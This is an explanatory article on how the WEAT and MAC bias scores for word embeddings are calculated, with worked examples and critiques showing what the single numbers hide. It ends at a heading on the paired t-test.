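# What single-number bias scores for word embeddings (WEAT and MAC) measure and what they leave out

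## Word vectors, similarity and the idea of a bias score

A word embedding is a table or model that gives each word a vector (a list of numbers), so that words with similar uses lie close together. Search engines, text classifiers and large language models all use such vectors. Because the vectors come from text that people wrote, they also reflect people's associations. In widely used embeddings, for example, men's first names are relatively close to words about careers, and women's are relatively close to words about family. The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) and mean average cosine (MAC) each summarize such patterns in a single number. WEAT compares two groups, such as male and female names, while MAC was designed for more than two groups. Researchers cite these scores as evidence that a model is biased or that they have corrected the bias.

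### From neighbouring words to vectors

Linguists proposed in the 1950s that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of *ongchoi*. A reader who sees the word near garlic, rice and salty sauces, and has seen spinach and chard in similar contexts, will guess that ongchoi is a leafy green. A computer can detect the same similarity by going through a large body of text and counting the words that appear near each word, for example within four words on either side. In the textbook's counts from Wikipedia, *digital* appears near *computer* 1,670 times and near *pie* 5 times, while *cherry* appears near *computer* 2 times and near *pie* 442 times. A word's counts form a vector, with one number for every word in the vocabulary.

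Vectors of raw counts contain tens of thousands of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Later methods learn much shorter vectors, often of about 300 numbers. A well-known example is GloVe (Pennington, Socher and Manning, 2014), which fits the vectors so that the similarity between two of them reflects how likely the two words are to occur near each other. No single number in a GloVe vector has a readable meaning, so analysts can learn from the vectors only by comparing them.

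GloVe is a static embedding, which means each word has one vector for all its uses. The rodent and the computer accessory share the vector for *mouse*, and the name *Will* shares one with the verb. Contextual embeddings, which models such as BERT produce, give a word a new vector in each sentence. This separates the two kinds of mouse, but when a test needs a single vector for a word, analysts have to construct it. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) did so by sampling up to 20 sentences for each word and combining the resulting vectors. Their paper, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, studies how WEAT behaves when a model's vectors are concentrated in a few directions.

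### Cosine similarity and the two kinds of word list

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors *u* and *v*:

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is 1 minus this value.

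The textbook's counts give an example small enough to draw on paper. If *data* and *computer* are the only neighbours, *digital* is the point (1683, 1670) and *information* is (3982, 3325). The products of their matching counts add up to 12,254,456, and the vectors' lengths are about 2,371 and 5,188. The cosine is therefore 0.996, which gives a distance of 0.004 and an angle of about five degrees. The vector for *information* is more than twice as long because its counts are higher, but the formula cancels out length, so only direction affects the cosine. If the two neighbours are *computer* and *pie* instead, *digital* is (1670, 5) and *cherry* is (2, 442). Their cosine is 0.008, so the vectors are almost at right angles.

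In a real embedding, a cosine of 0.3 means little by itself. In the preprint that introduced WEAT, *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016) concede that such similarities "notoriously lack any intuitive interpretation". Comparing similarities is more informative. If *programmer* lies closer to *man* than to *woman*, that is weak evidence of a stereotype, since most words have several senses and any one pair may be a fluke. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore compared whole lists of words.

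WEAT measures how strongly target words are associated with attribute words. In the simplest WEAT, the targets are 25 flowers and 25 insects, and the attributes are 25 pleasant words (*caress*, *freedom*, *sunrise*) and 25 unpleasant ones (*filth*, *murder*, *vomit*). Each target word's association score is its mean cosine with the pleasant words minus its mean cosine with the unpleasant words. WEAT then takes the difference between the flowers' mean score and the insects' mean score and divides it by the standard deviation of all the scores to get an effect size, *d*.

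A WEAT test with fifty target words and fifty attribute words combines 2,500 cosines into one value of *d*. Based on the list sizes that Ono and colleagues give for the ten standard tests, the number of cosines ranges from 168 for the test on mental and physical diseases to 3,200 for the largest test on European-American and African-American names.

### The reaction-time test behind WEAT

WEAT's design and most of its word lists come from psychology. It is modeled on the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) presented in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition* with a thought experiment. A person first says "hello" to every male face or male name and "goodbye" to every female one, as fast as possible, which is easy. The person then says "hello" to male faces and female names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Most people would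 slow down or make mistakes on the second task because its pairings conflict with associations they already have.

The laboratory version has five steps. Participants first sort target words with two keys, for instance flowers with the left and insects with the right. They then sort pleasant and unpleasant words with the same keys. In the third step the two tasks alternate, so flowers share a key with pleasant words. The fourth step swaps the keys for flowers and insects, and the fifth repeats the combined task with insects sharing the pleasant key. The measure is the difference in average response time between the two combined tasks.

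On average, 32 students responded 167 milliseconds more slowly when insects were paired with pleasant words. When Greenwald and colleagues pooled this test with a similar one on musical instruments and weapons, the effect was 223 milliseconds for students who did the easy pairing first and 129 for those who did it second. The scores correlated only weakly, at about 0.19, with the same students' stated feelings about flowers, insects, instruments and weapons, perhaps because people differ too little in how much they like flowers for a correlation to show. Psychologists still argue over what the IAT reveals about a person.

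Caliskan-Islam and colleagues adapted the test to embeddings by assuming that high cosine similarity corresponds to a short reaction time. They reused the stimuli of earlier studies, except for some names that were too rare in the web text, so nobody could accuse them of picking words to fit the result. In GloVe, they found every association they looked for from the psychological literature.

Effect sizes from people and from word vectors look alike but are scaled differently. The IAT measures a difference relative to the variation among people, while WEAT measures it relative to the variation among words. For male and female names with career and family words, the IAT gave 0.72 across 38,797 people and WEAT gave 1.81 across 16 names, but this does not mean that GloVe is two and a half times as biased as the public. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues ruled out comparing the two numbers directly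 because an embedding combines the writing of millions of people without preserving how those writers differed.

### Bias and harm

In these scores, "bias" is a neutral term for a systematic difference in association. The preference for flowers over insects is a bias in this sense, and nobody proposes to remove it. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues reserve the word "prejudice" for harmful biases. They argue that only its consequences distinguish prejudice from other biases, so that no algorithm could identify it from the vectors alone.

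In their data on 50 occupations, the association of each job title with female words correlated at 0.90 with the percentage of women among US workers in that job, so the embedding accurately described the labour market in 2015. The same association could keep people from getting jobs if a program used it to rank applicants for a nursing or an engineering post. They also describe a program that rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. European-American names lie closer to pleasant words than African-American names do, so the names in the cast would raise or lower a review's score. The vectors are the same whether the use is harmless or harmful, and judging the use requires knowledge of a society that *d* does not contain.

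### Three uses of one number

Researchers use bias scores to show that a stereotype is present, to compare models or time periods, and to check whether debiasing (changing the vectors to weaken a stereotype) has worked.

*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) is a recent example of detection, a hiring audit in which six chat models played the recruiter. Women received lower recommendation scores for job advertisements full of words like *competitive* and *decisive* than for ones full of words like *collaborative* and *supportive* (6.72 against 7.53 on a ten-point scale). As supporting evidence, the study ran WEAT on two separate embedding models, with whole advertisements in place of target words, and found that the competitive advertisements were more strongly associated with male words, with *d* between 1.01 and 1.45. But the WEAT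 results support the audit only loosely. When the chat models saw only the job titles, wording made no significant difference to women's scores, so the effect came from the descriptions. In one of the embedding models, Google's Gemma, the titles instead produced the larger effect size, 1.42 against 1.01.

In *Gendered Cultural Discourse in Japan across the Prewar–Postwar Transition*, Sakai, Kwak and colleagues (2025) trained a separate embedding on Japanese books and magazines for each year to compare word associations over time. They tracked the difference between a word's similarity to female words and its similarity to male words, the quantity from which WEAT is calculated. Words for work and politics moved away from the female words until about 1945 and towards them afterwards, while words for the home showed no significant trend. The method is appealing because no survey could now recover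 the attitudes of 1910. As a check, they compared their results for 18 occupations with census figures and found a correlation of 0.364, far below the 0.90 for American job titles.

Comparisons across languages can be read in a similar way. *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi* (2026) reports effect sizes (*d*) for gender of 0.93 in Hindi and 0.94 in English, both from one multilingual model. These close values suggest equally strong stereotypes only if *d* has the same scale for two different sets of words.

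Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) use WEAT for detection, comparison and debiasing in *BhashaKritika*, a paper on synthetic training data for Indian languages. They generated about 540 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text in ten languages, trained embeddings on the Hindi part, and tested them for gender, caste, race, religious and regional bias. They detected a gender effect size of 1.58 in generated stories. They also compared the religious bias of textbook-style synthetic text (1.14) with that of the web pages it was based on (1.43), and concluded that their data are less biased. To reduce bias, they replaced about 20 stereotyped passages per target term with passages that reversed the stereotype and retrained the embedding. They describe this method as scalable and report that the effect size fell from 1.34 to 1.29.

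That last conclusion depends heavily on a difference of 0.05. The paper gives three effect sizes for religious bias in unmodified, textbook-style synthetic Hindi: 1.3 in the general audit, 1.34 before the intervention and 1.14 in the comparison with the web. The samples presumably differed. If so, the choice of sample changed the score by as much as 0.20, four times the improvement attributed to the intervention.

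WEAT is used in many fields. Ono and colleagues list applications of WEAT and its variants to clinical notes, legal opinions, court proceedings and two centuries of books, and adaptations to images, speech and generated video. Ready-made software has made the test even easier to run. Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) call WEAT the most famous metric of its kind in their paper on *FairLangProc*, a Python package for measuring and reducing bias in language models. The user supplies four word lists and the package returns an effect size. The paper's worked example uses five words in each list, for mathematics, the arts, men and women, with the significance test turned off.

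The example also swaps the roles of the lists. In the 2016 study, the school subjects were the targets and the gender words were the attributes, whereas the package's formula treats the gender words as the targets. The swap doesn't change the gap between the averages, but it generally changes the effect size, because WEAT divides that gap by the spread of the target words' scores.

The requirements for a bias score depend on its use. To detect a stereotype, researchers need a score that would rarely arise by chance. To compare two embeddings, they need scores on a common scale. Claiming that debiasing worked is more demanding than either, because a lower score must mean that the stereotype has weakened, not just moved to words outside the score's word lists.

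The effect size *d* can be misread because it keeps the difference between two groups' average associations but drops the level of each. Kitahara and Yamaguchi infer from their positive effect sizes that the cooperative advertisements must, "by construction", lie closer to female words than to male ones. But suppose competitive advertisements have an average association of 0.06 with male words and cooperative ones 0.02, so that both kinds lean male. If the averages in another model are 0.02 and −0.02, the two kinds lean opposite ways, yet *d* is the same if the spread is equal. The study's plot of the individual advertisements can show which case holds. For both WEAT and MAC, the question is what else is lost when hundreds or thousands of similarities are reduced to one value, and for which of the three uses that loss changes the conclusion.

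## Calculating WEAT and reading its effect size

Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) define WEAT in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, released as a preprint in 2016 and later published in *Science*. WEAT needs two equally long lists of target words, *X* and *Y*, and two lists of attribute words, *A* and *B*. The test on names and careers uses eight male names for *X*, eight female names for *Y*, eight career words for *A* and eight family words for *B*.

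### From cosines to an effect size

The calculation starts with an association score for each target word *w*:

s(*w*, *A*, *B*) = mean of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − mean of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

A positive score means that the word is closer, on average, to list *A* than to list *B*. Adding up the scores in each target list and subtracting one sum from the other gives the test statistic:

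S(*X*, *Y*, *A*, *B*) = sum of s(*x*, *A*, *B*) over *X* − sum of s(*y*, *A*, *B*) over *Y*

Its purpose is to feed the permutation test, which reshuffles the target words between *X* and *Y* to see how often chance gives a larger value. The effect size, which most papers quote, uses means in place of sums and divides by a standard deviation:

*d* = (mean of s over *X* − mean of s over *Y*) / (standard deviation of s over all words in *X* and *Y*)

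*A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty in Word Embedding Bias Estimation* (Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak, 2024), which argues against single-number scores, gives an example small enough to check by hand. The target lists are {*he*, *man*} and {*she*, *woman*}, and the attribute lists are {*boss*, *architect*} and {*nurse*, *receptionist*}. *He* has cosines of 0.6 and 0.7 with the first two jobs and 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two, so its association score is 0.65 − 0.15 = 0.5. The remaining scores are 0.3 for *man*, −0.6 for *woman* and −0.3 for *she*.

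The test statistic is (0.5 + 0.3) − (−0.6 − 0.3) = 1.7. The means of the two lists are 0.4 and −0.45, so they differ by 0.85. The last step is to divide this difference by the standard deviation of the four scores. The 2017 formula doesn't specify whether to calculate that standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the number of values, *n*, or by *n* − 1, and programs differ. With *n*, the standard deviation is 0.444 and *d* is 1.92. With *n* − 1, it is 0.512 and *d* is 1.66. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak print 1.93 because they round the first standard deviation to 0.44 before dividing.

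The supplement to *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that the original code used *n* − 1. Using *n* − 1 instead of *n* lowers *d* by 13% with four target words, 3% with 16 and 1% with 50. Two programs can therefore give different effect sizes for the same vectors for this reason alone, and a 3% difference is comparable to some of the improvements reported in papers on debiasing.

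Caliskan and colleagues also defined a score for single words, the Word Embedding Factual Association Test (WEFAT). It divides a word's association score by the standard deviation of that word's cosines with all the attribute words. The WEFAT scores of job titles had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women in each job. Like *d*, WEFAT is a difference between two means divided by the standard deviation of all the values, so most of what follows also applies to it.

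### The case that Caliskan and colleagues made

In their 2017 paper, Caliskan and colleagues needed to know only whether one word list was closer than another to the pleasant words, so their argument does not depend on any particular cosine having a meaning. Their word lists came from psychology, and they could not have tuned the vectors because they downloaded a GloVe embedding that others had already trained on 840 billion tokens of web text.

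All ten tests came out in the expected direction, with *d* between 1.06 (mathematics and the arts) and 1.81 (names and careers), and the largest *p*-value was 0.018. Eight of the tests have a counterpart in the IAT. The other two use names from a field experiment in which the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan answered 1,300 job advertisements with nearly 5,000 résumés that differed only in the applicant's name. Applicants with European-American names were 50% more likely to get an interview. In GloVe, these European-American names were closer to pleasant words than the African-American names were. Caliskan and colleagues offer this as further evidence that implicit bias contributes to decisions about whom to interview.

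Caliskan and colleagues then repeated the tests on a second embedding, trained with a different method, word2vec, on about 100 billion tokens of Google News. Nine of the ten associations appeared again. The preference for young people's names over old people's names did not, with *d* falling from 1.21 to −0.08. That test has only eight names in each list, and several of them are rare in the news. They thought it possible that every implicit human bias shows up in the statistics of language, and they called for research to test this.

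Caliskan et al. printed the human and machine effect sizes side by side to show that both were high, but warned against comparing them directly, since WEAT's "subjects" are words and the web text does not represent any one population.

Their own table supports the warning. Among the eight tests with human results, the one with the largest effect in GloVe (names and careers) has the smallest effect in people. Across all eight, the rank correlation between the GloVe and human effects is −0.02, which is almost no relationship. Eight pairs are too few to prove much. But WEAT became famous because vectors and people showed biases in the same direction, and nothing in the table supports reading a larger *d* as a stronger human prejudice.

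### Why *d* cannot exceed 2

For target lists of equal size, *d* always lies between −2 and 2, because the gap between the lists contributes to the standard deviation as well as to the numerator. Let *g* be the gap between the lists' mean scores. The overall mean lies halfway between them, so each list's mean is *g*/2 away from it. The variance of all the scores is then (*g*/2)² plus *W*, the average variance within the lists, and the effect size becomes:

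*d* = *g* / √(*g*²/4 + *W*)

If the words within each list all have the same score, *W* is zero, the denominator is *g*/2 and *d* is exactly 2. Any variation within the lists makes *d* smaller. In the four-word example, *g*²/4 is 0.181 and *W* is 0.016, so the gap accounts for more than 90% of the variance and *d* is close to its maximum.

Dividing by *n* − 1 lowers the maximum to 1.73 for four target words and 1.94 for sixteen. The 1.81 for names and careers is therefore 93% of the maximum, and word2vec's 1.89 for the same words is 98%. When the divisor is *n*, lists of unequal length raise the maximum above 2, for example to 2.31 for lists of 5 and 15 words.

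The bound helps catch errors. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak write that the scores in the 2017 paper range "from 2.06 to 1.81", but 2.06 is impossible when the lists are the same length. The lowest value in the original table is 1.06.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024) prove the bound in a different way in *Semantic Properties of Cosine Based Bias Scores for Word Embeddings*, and they consider it an advantage of WEAT. They argue that raw association scores have no fixed range. The highest association score any word could have is the distance between the averages of the two attribute lists, after every attribute vector is scaled to length 1, and this distance differs from model to model. A score of 0.1 might be near the maximum in one model and unremarkable in another. The effect size has the same maximum in every model, whatever the attributes, so they classify it as comparable between models.

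To show how much the distance varies, they calculated it for 25 pairs of gender words in ten language models and got values from 0.198 to 5.206. The value 5.206 cannot be right, because two averages of vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart. Presumably the program did not scale the vectors to length 1, which would make the other nine values doubtful too, but the argument does not depend on any of these values.

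The shared maximum of 2 makes effect sizes only weakly comparable between two models, because a value of 1.2 may not represent the same strength of association in both.

### Magnitude, spread and list length

The examples below apply the formula (with *n* as the divisor) to invented scores, so their results do not come from the literature.

Dividing all four scores in the example by 100 gives 0.005, 0.003, −0.006 and −0.003. The gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.0085, but the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor, so *d* is still 1.92. Someone who sees only *d* cannot tell whether *he* is much closer to *boss* than to *nurse* or the difference is barely measurable. This does little harm when detecting stereotypes, since a tiny difference can still be systematic. It is a serious problem when judging debiasing, because a method that made every association a hundred times weaker would appear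 to have had no effect.

The spread within the lists can reverse a comparison between two models. Suppose the first model's scores are 0.02 and 0.02 in one list and −0.02 and −0.02 in the other. The gap between the means is 0.04, the standard deviation is 0.02 and *d* is 2, the maximum. Suppose the second model's scores are 0.5 and −0.1 in one list and 0.1 and −0.5 in the other. The gap is 0.4, ten times as large, but the standard deviation is 0.36, so *d* is only 1.11. The first model is more biased by effect size, even though the second has the larger gap and contains individual words with associations 25 times as strong.

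Schröder and colleagues found a case of this kind in DistilBERT, a small language model. They calculated association scores for stereotypically male and female job titles, using a longer and a shorter selection of titles. The shorter selection had the lower *d*, even though its two groups were clearly separate and those in the longer selection were only almost separate. Large differences in *d* may still be informative, since in another model, GPT, the two groups overlapped heavily and *d* was low. Schröder and colleagues conclude that WEAT is suitable for confirming that a bias exists but not for measuring how large it is.

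Associations can also cancel out. If both lists contain one word with a score of 0.5 and one with −0.5, the two means are equal and *d* is 0, although all four words have strong associations. Schröder and colleagues regard this as a defect, since by their definition a set of words is biased if even one supposedly neutral word in it is closer to one group than to another. The objection is fair when someone cites a low *d* as proof that a model is unbiased, but WEAT measures the difference between two lists, and these two have the same scores. If every target word has a score of exactly zero, the model is as neutral as it can be, but *d* is undefined because the standard deviation is also zero.

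The number of attribute words also affects the result. Let the true gap between the two target lists be 0.02, and let the individual cosines vary independently around their means with a standard deviation of 0.08, which is roughly what Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak observed for neutral words. An association score is the difference between two averages of *k* cosines, so its variance within a list is 2 × 0.08² / *k*. Longer attribute lists average out more of the variation, and *d* climbs while the gap stays where it was:

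| Attribute words per list | Standard deviation of scores within a target list | *d* |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.040 | 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.023 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.011 | 1.32 |
| 400 | 0.006 | 1.74 |

These values are what *d* approaches with many target words. With few, it would scatter around them.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak object to this step, which they call pre-averaging. Averages vary less than the cosines behind them, so dividing by the standard deviation of the averages tends to make an effect look strong. Dividing the gap by the standard deviation of the raw cosines would give 0.02 / 0.08 = 0.25 for every row of the table.

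Averaging has a reasonable defence. A psychologist who asks 100 questions about a trait measures it more precisely than one who asks 8, and that precision increases the standardized difference between two groups of people. If the attribute words are a fair sample of what "pleasant" means, the longer list gives a better measurement of each name, and a higher *d* reflects how reliably the names can be told apart. On this view, the table shows *d* working properly. Even so, effect sizes from tests with different list lengths can't be compared without accounting for the lengths.

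Real cosines are not independent, which limits how much adding attribute words can raise *d*. Some names are closer to pleasant words than others in the same list, and averaging over more attribute words does not remove that variation. If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.03, *d* rises from 0.39 with 8 attribute words to 0.51 with 25 and then levels off at 0.63.

The 2017 paper tested the résumé names with two sets of pleasant and unpleasant words, one with 25 words per list and one with 8. As expected, *d* was higher with the longer lists, at 1.50 compared with 1.28 in GloVe and 1.24 compared with 0.72 in word2vec. But if all the variation within the lists were independent noise, going from 8 words to 25 should have raised *d* to about 1.64 in GloVe and 1.12 in word2vec. The actual value was lower than this in GloVe and higher in word2vec, so the choice of words must have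 mattered as well as their number.

### Why "small", "medium" and "large" do not carry over

Psychologists often describe effect sizes using the statistician Jacob Cohen's labels, in which 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Caliskan and colleagues quote these thresholds when they introduce the human result for flowers and insects (1.35), and they report their own result for GloVe (1.50) two sentences later. A reader could easily conclude that the vectors contain a very large bias. Manoj and colleagues, who tested synthetic Hindi text, similarly treat values above 1.0 as typical of strong stereotypes.

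Cohen's *d* usually divides by the standard deviation within the groups, so it has no maximum. WEAT divides by the standard deviation of both groups together, which gives its effect size a maximum. For small effects the two scales nearly agree, and 0.8 on Cohen's is about 0.74 on WEAT's when the lists are long. They diverge near WEAT's maximum. On Cohen's scale, the published 1.50 for flowers and insects becomes about 2.3. For names and careers, GloVe's 1.81 becomes 4.9 and word2vec's 1.89 becomes roughly 8. This close to the maximum, a difference of 0.08 means that the names within each list differ far less in word2vec than in GloVe, relative to the gap between the lists.

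In a WEAT with eight words per list, a "medium" effect is about what random splitting produces. If any 16 words with different scores are split at random into two lists of eight, the root mean square of *d* over all possible splits is exactly 0.5, Cohen's threshold for a medium effect (using *n* − 1 as the divisor in the standard deviation). For two lists of equal length, the root mean square is 2 divided by the square root of the total number of target words, so it falls to 0.28 with 50 words.

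Cohen's labels were also meant for variation among people, where a large effect is large relative to the ordinary differences between individuals. The spread in WEAT depends on which words the researcher chose. A list of typical examples, such as eight very common male names, is likely to vary less than a list that includes unusual ones. Replacing a few names can move a result from one of Cohen's categories to another without any change to the embedding.

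### Medians and other distances

WEAT's use of the mean and of cosine similarity is a convention, and other choices are possible. Azarpanah and Farhadloo (2021) tried many of them in *Measuring Biases of Word Embeddings*. They ran the ten standard tests on six models, replacing the mean over each attribute list with the median, the minimum or the maximum, and replacing the cosine with three measures of distance. Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two vectors, and Manhattan distance is the sum of the differences between their entries. Mahalanobis distance takes into account how the attribute words themselves are spread out, which is difficult to estimate from short lists, so they had to add synonyms first. A selection of their results for GloVe shows how uneven the consequences are:

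| Test | Mean cosine (standard WEAT) | Median cosine | Mean Euclidean | Mean Manhattan | Mean Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers and insects, pleasantness | 1.50 | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| Male and female names, career and family | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.80 | 1.78 | 1.17 |
| Résumé names, 25 attribute words per list | 1.50 | 1.02 | 1.51 | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Résumé names, 8 attribute words per list | 1.28 | 1.39 | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.17 |
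| Mental and physical diseases, temporary and permanent | 1.38 | 0.83 | 1.47 | 1.50 | 0.99 |

The result for flowers and insects hardly depends on the method, but the racial bias in the résumé names is large by one measure and close to zero by another. With medians, the shorter attribute lists give a higher value than the longer ones, whereas the standard calculation gives the reverse.

Cosine and Euclidean distance agree closely throughout. When all vectors have length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 × the cosine, so the two measures rank word pairs by similarity in the same order. Any disagreement comes from averaging distances instead of squared distances, or from differences in the vectors' lengths, which the cosine ignores.

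Across all models and distance measures, the average *d* was 0.80 with the mean, 0.74 with the median, 0.68 with the minimum and 0.65 with the maximum. Azarpanah and Farhadloo take this as evidence that the mean is better at revealing bias. But a measure that produces larger numbers is better only if the bias really is that large, and their experiment had no independent standard for checking this. A better reason to keep the mean is that it uses every word and makes results comparable with earlier work. The median is a useful check, because if it gives a much smaller *d* than the mean, as for the diseases, a few attribute words may account for much of the effect.

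Azarpanah and Farhadloo also tried a fifth option. For each target word, it takes the smallest difference between the word's distance to any word in *A* and its distance to any word in *B*. With 25 words per list, there are 625 differences to choose from, and the smallest is nearly always close to zero. The average *d* fell to 0.39, and they warn that someone could use this version to claim misleadingly that a model has no bias.

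Their formula also differs from the original by taking the absolute value of the difference between the lists, so a stereotype and its exact opposite get the same score. In word2vec, for instance, their result for young and old people's names is 0.09, compared with −0.08 in the 2017 paper. These values are too small for the sign to matter, but averages over many tests count any reversed association as bias in the expected direction.

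### Recalculating a published effect size

The formula printed in a paper is not always the one its program uses. Manoj and colleagues define the effect size as the test statistic S divided by the standard deviation. Since S is a difference between sums, this would make *d* grow in proportion to the number of target words. With ten words per list, *d* would be ten times too large.

The paper's appendix contains enough data to check. It lists association scores for ten negative Hindi words (such as those for *violent* and *extremist*) and ten positive ones (such as the word for *peaceful*), measured in the web text behind the paper's synthetic data. A positive score means that a word is closer to Muslim terms than to Hindu ones. The negative words average 0.090 and the positive ones −0.046, a gap of 0.136. The standard deviation of the 20 scores, with *n* as the divisor, is 0.095. Dividing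 the gap by the standard deviation gives 1.43, the effect size in the paper. The printed formula would give about 14. The program evidently used means, so the error is only in the formula. The check also shows that the program treated the adjectives as the target words, although the paper describes the religious terms as the targets.

Manoj and colleagues helpfully report S next to *d*, which few papers do. Because they used the same word lists for every type of text, the S values show what dividing by the standard deviation removes. The caste effect size is 1.00 in blog posts, Reddit-style posts and stories, but S is 0.83, 0.70 and 0.52 respectively. For religion, how-to articles have a much higher *d* than blog posts (1.73 against 1.39) but a lower S (0.91 against 1.02).

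The same problem affects their claim that the synthetic text is less biased than the web pages it came from. The claim is well supported for religion, where S fell by 31%, from 1.35 to 0.93, more than the 20% drop in *d*. For skin colour, *d* fell from 1.46 to 1.29, but S only fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The words for dark and fair skin were almost as far apart as before, and *d* fell mainly because the scores had become more spread out.

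## Calculating MAC, the score for more than two groups

WEAT compares two groups at a time, so a study of three religions would need three tests, one for each pair, and a study of five would need ten. In *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019) extended a debiasing method from two groups to several, and they wanted a single score for all the groups to tell whether it worked.

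They trained their embeddings on about 56 million sentences that people in the United States had posted on Reddit. To show that the vectors contained stereotypes, they trained five embeddings on the same text and kept only the analogies that all five produced. Among these, *black* was to *homeless* as *caucasian* was to *servicemen*, and *muslim* was to *uneducated* as *christian* was to *intellectually*. They proposed MAC to measure such associations before and after debiasing.

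### From distances to one average

MAC takes one list of target words, *T*, and any number of attribute lists, *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. The paper's example has *church*, *synagogue* and *mosque* as targets and words such as *violent*, *liberal* and *conservative* as attributes. The attributes are meant to be words that no target should be associated with.

The calculation starts with the mean cosine distance between one target word *t* and one attribute list:

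S(*t*, *A*ⱼ) = mean of 1 − cos(*t*, *a*) over all *a* in *A*ⱼ

MAC is the average of these values over every combination of a target word and an attribute list:

MAC(*T*, *A*) = mean of S(*t*, *A*ⱼ) over all *t* in *T* and all lists *A*ⱼ

Manzini and colleagues call the score "mean average cosine similarity", but their formula averages cosine distances, so a higher MAC means less similarity. MAC can range from 0 to 2, and the paper treats a move towards 1 as a reduction in bias. Before debiasing, its MAC for religion was 0.859. This means that the average similarity between the religious words and the stereotypes was only 0.141, although someone who took the name literally would read 0.859 as high similarity.

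A little algebra shows how much the averaging removes. Scale every vector to length 1, let *t̄* be the average of the target vectors, and let *m* be the average of the attribute lists' own averages. Then:

MAC = 1 − *t̄* · *m*

The formula therefore gives the same result as merging *church*, *synagogue* and *mosque* into one vector, merging all the stereotypes into another, and comparing the two. The score does not depend on which religion is close to which stereotype. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak likewise write that the distinction between attribute sets "plays no real role" in the calculation. Dividing the attributes into sets affects only their weights. If one set has 5 words and another has 20, each word in the smaller set counts four times as much.

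### Patterns that MAC cannot tell apart

Suppose a word has an average similarity of 0.4 to one stereotype list and −0.4 to another. Its distances are 0.6 and 1.4, so its MAC is exactly 1. A word unrelated to either list has two distances of 1 and gets the same score. An average similarity as low as −0.4 would be unusual in a real embedding, but MAC can hide a stereotype without any negative values. In the following invented cases there are two groups, each with a list of words that stereotype it:

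| Pattern | Group 1, list 1 | Group 1, list 2 | Group 2, list 1 | Group 2, list 2 | MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each group tied to its own stereotype | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Each group tied to the other's stereotype | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Group 1 tied to both, group 2 to neither | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Both groups tied equally to both | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.85 |

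The first four columns of numbers are average similarities. They add up to 0.6 in every row, so MAC is always 0.85, whether the embedding reproduces the stereotypes, reverses them or treats the groups alike. WEAT distinguishes the first two rows, because the gap between the groups' association scores is 0.6 in the first and −0.6 in the second. But the gap is zero in the last two rows, so WEAT also fails to detect the case in which one group is associated with every stereotype and the other with none.

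MAC also depends on the number of groups, which is awkward for a score designed for several groups. If each group has a similarity of 0.3 to its own stereotype and 0 to all the others, MAC is 0.85 with two groups, 0.90 with three and 0.94 with five. The stereotypes are equally strong each time, but with *n* groups, only 1/*n* of the combinations match a group with its own stereotype. The others have a similarity of 0, so adding groups lowers the average similarity and raises MAC.

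If no religion should be associated with *violent*, then an embedding that associates all of them with it equally has a problem. MAC can detect this problem, which a score based on differences between groups would miss, but only if the attribute words are ones that no group should be close to. *Violent* arguably qualifies. *Liberal* and *conservative* are harder to justify because people write about religion and politics together, and an embedding with *church* at right angles to *conservative* would leave out some ordinary information about the world.

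### A similarity of 0.141 and nothing to compare it with

A MAC of 1 indicates the absence of bias only if unbiased words have an average cosine similarity of zero, which real embeddings give no reason to expect. Words can be similar because they are the same part of speech, are about equally common or appear in the same kinds of conversation. In some models, nearly all vectors point in roughly the same direction. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, warn that MAC may detect a bias just because a model's vectors are close together in general. If unrelated words have an average cosine similarity of 0.3, a set of unbiased words gets a MAC of 0.7.

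For this reason, we can't tell whether the 0.141 for religion is high. We would need to know how similar the same attribute words are to control words, which are neutral words with no stereotype attached. If the names of kitchen utensils also had an average similarity of 0.14 to these attributes, the religious words would not be unusual. If the utensils averaged 0.02, something else would have to explain most of the 0.141, though it could still be a shared topic rather than prejudice.

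The unknown baseline also makes it hard to compare MAC across topics. Manzini and colleagues report scores before debiasing of 0.623 for gender and 0.892 for race, or average similarities of 0.377 and 0.108. We can't conclude from these scores that the embedding is more than three times as biased about gender as about race, because they use different targets and attributes, and each set of words has its own baseline.

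The baseline matters less when comparing MAC before and after debiasing, since both scores use the same word lists. But debiasing can also change the baseline. If a method pushes all word vectors apart, not just those of stereotyped words, MAC will move towards 1, and only control words would show that the effect was general.

### What the paired t-test tests

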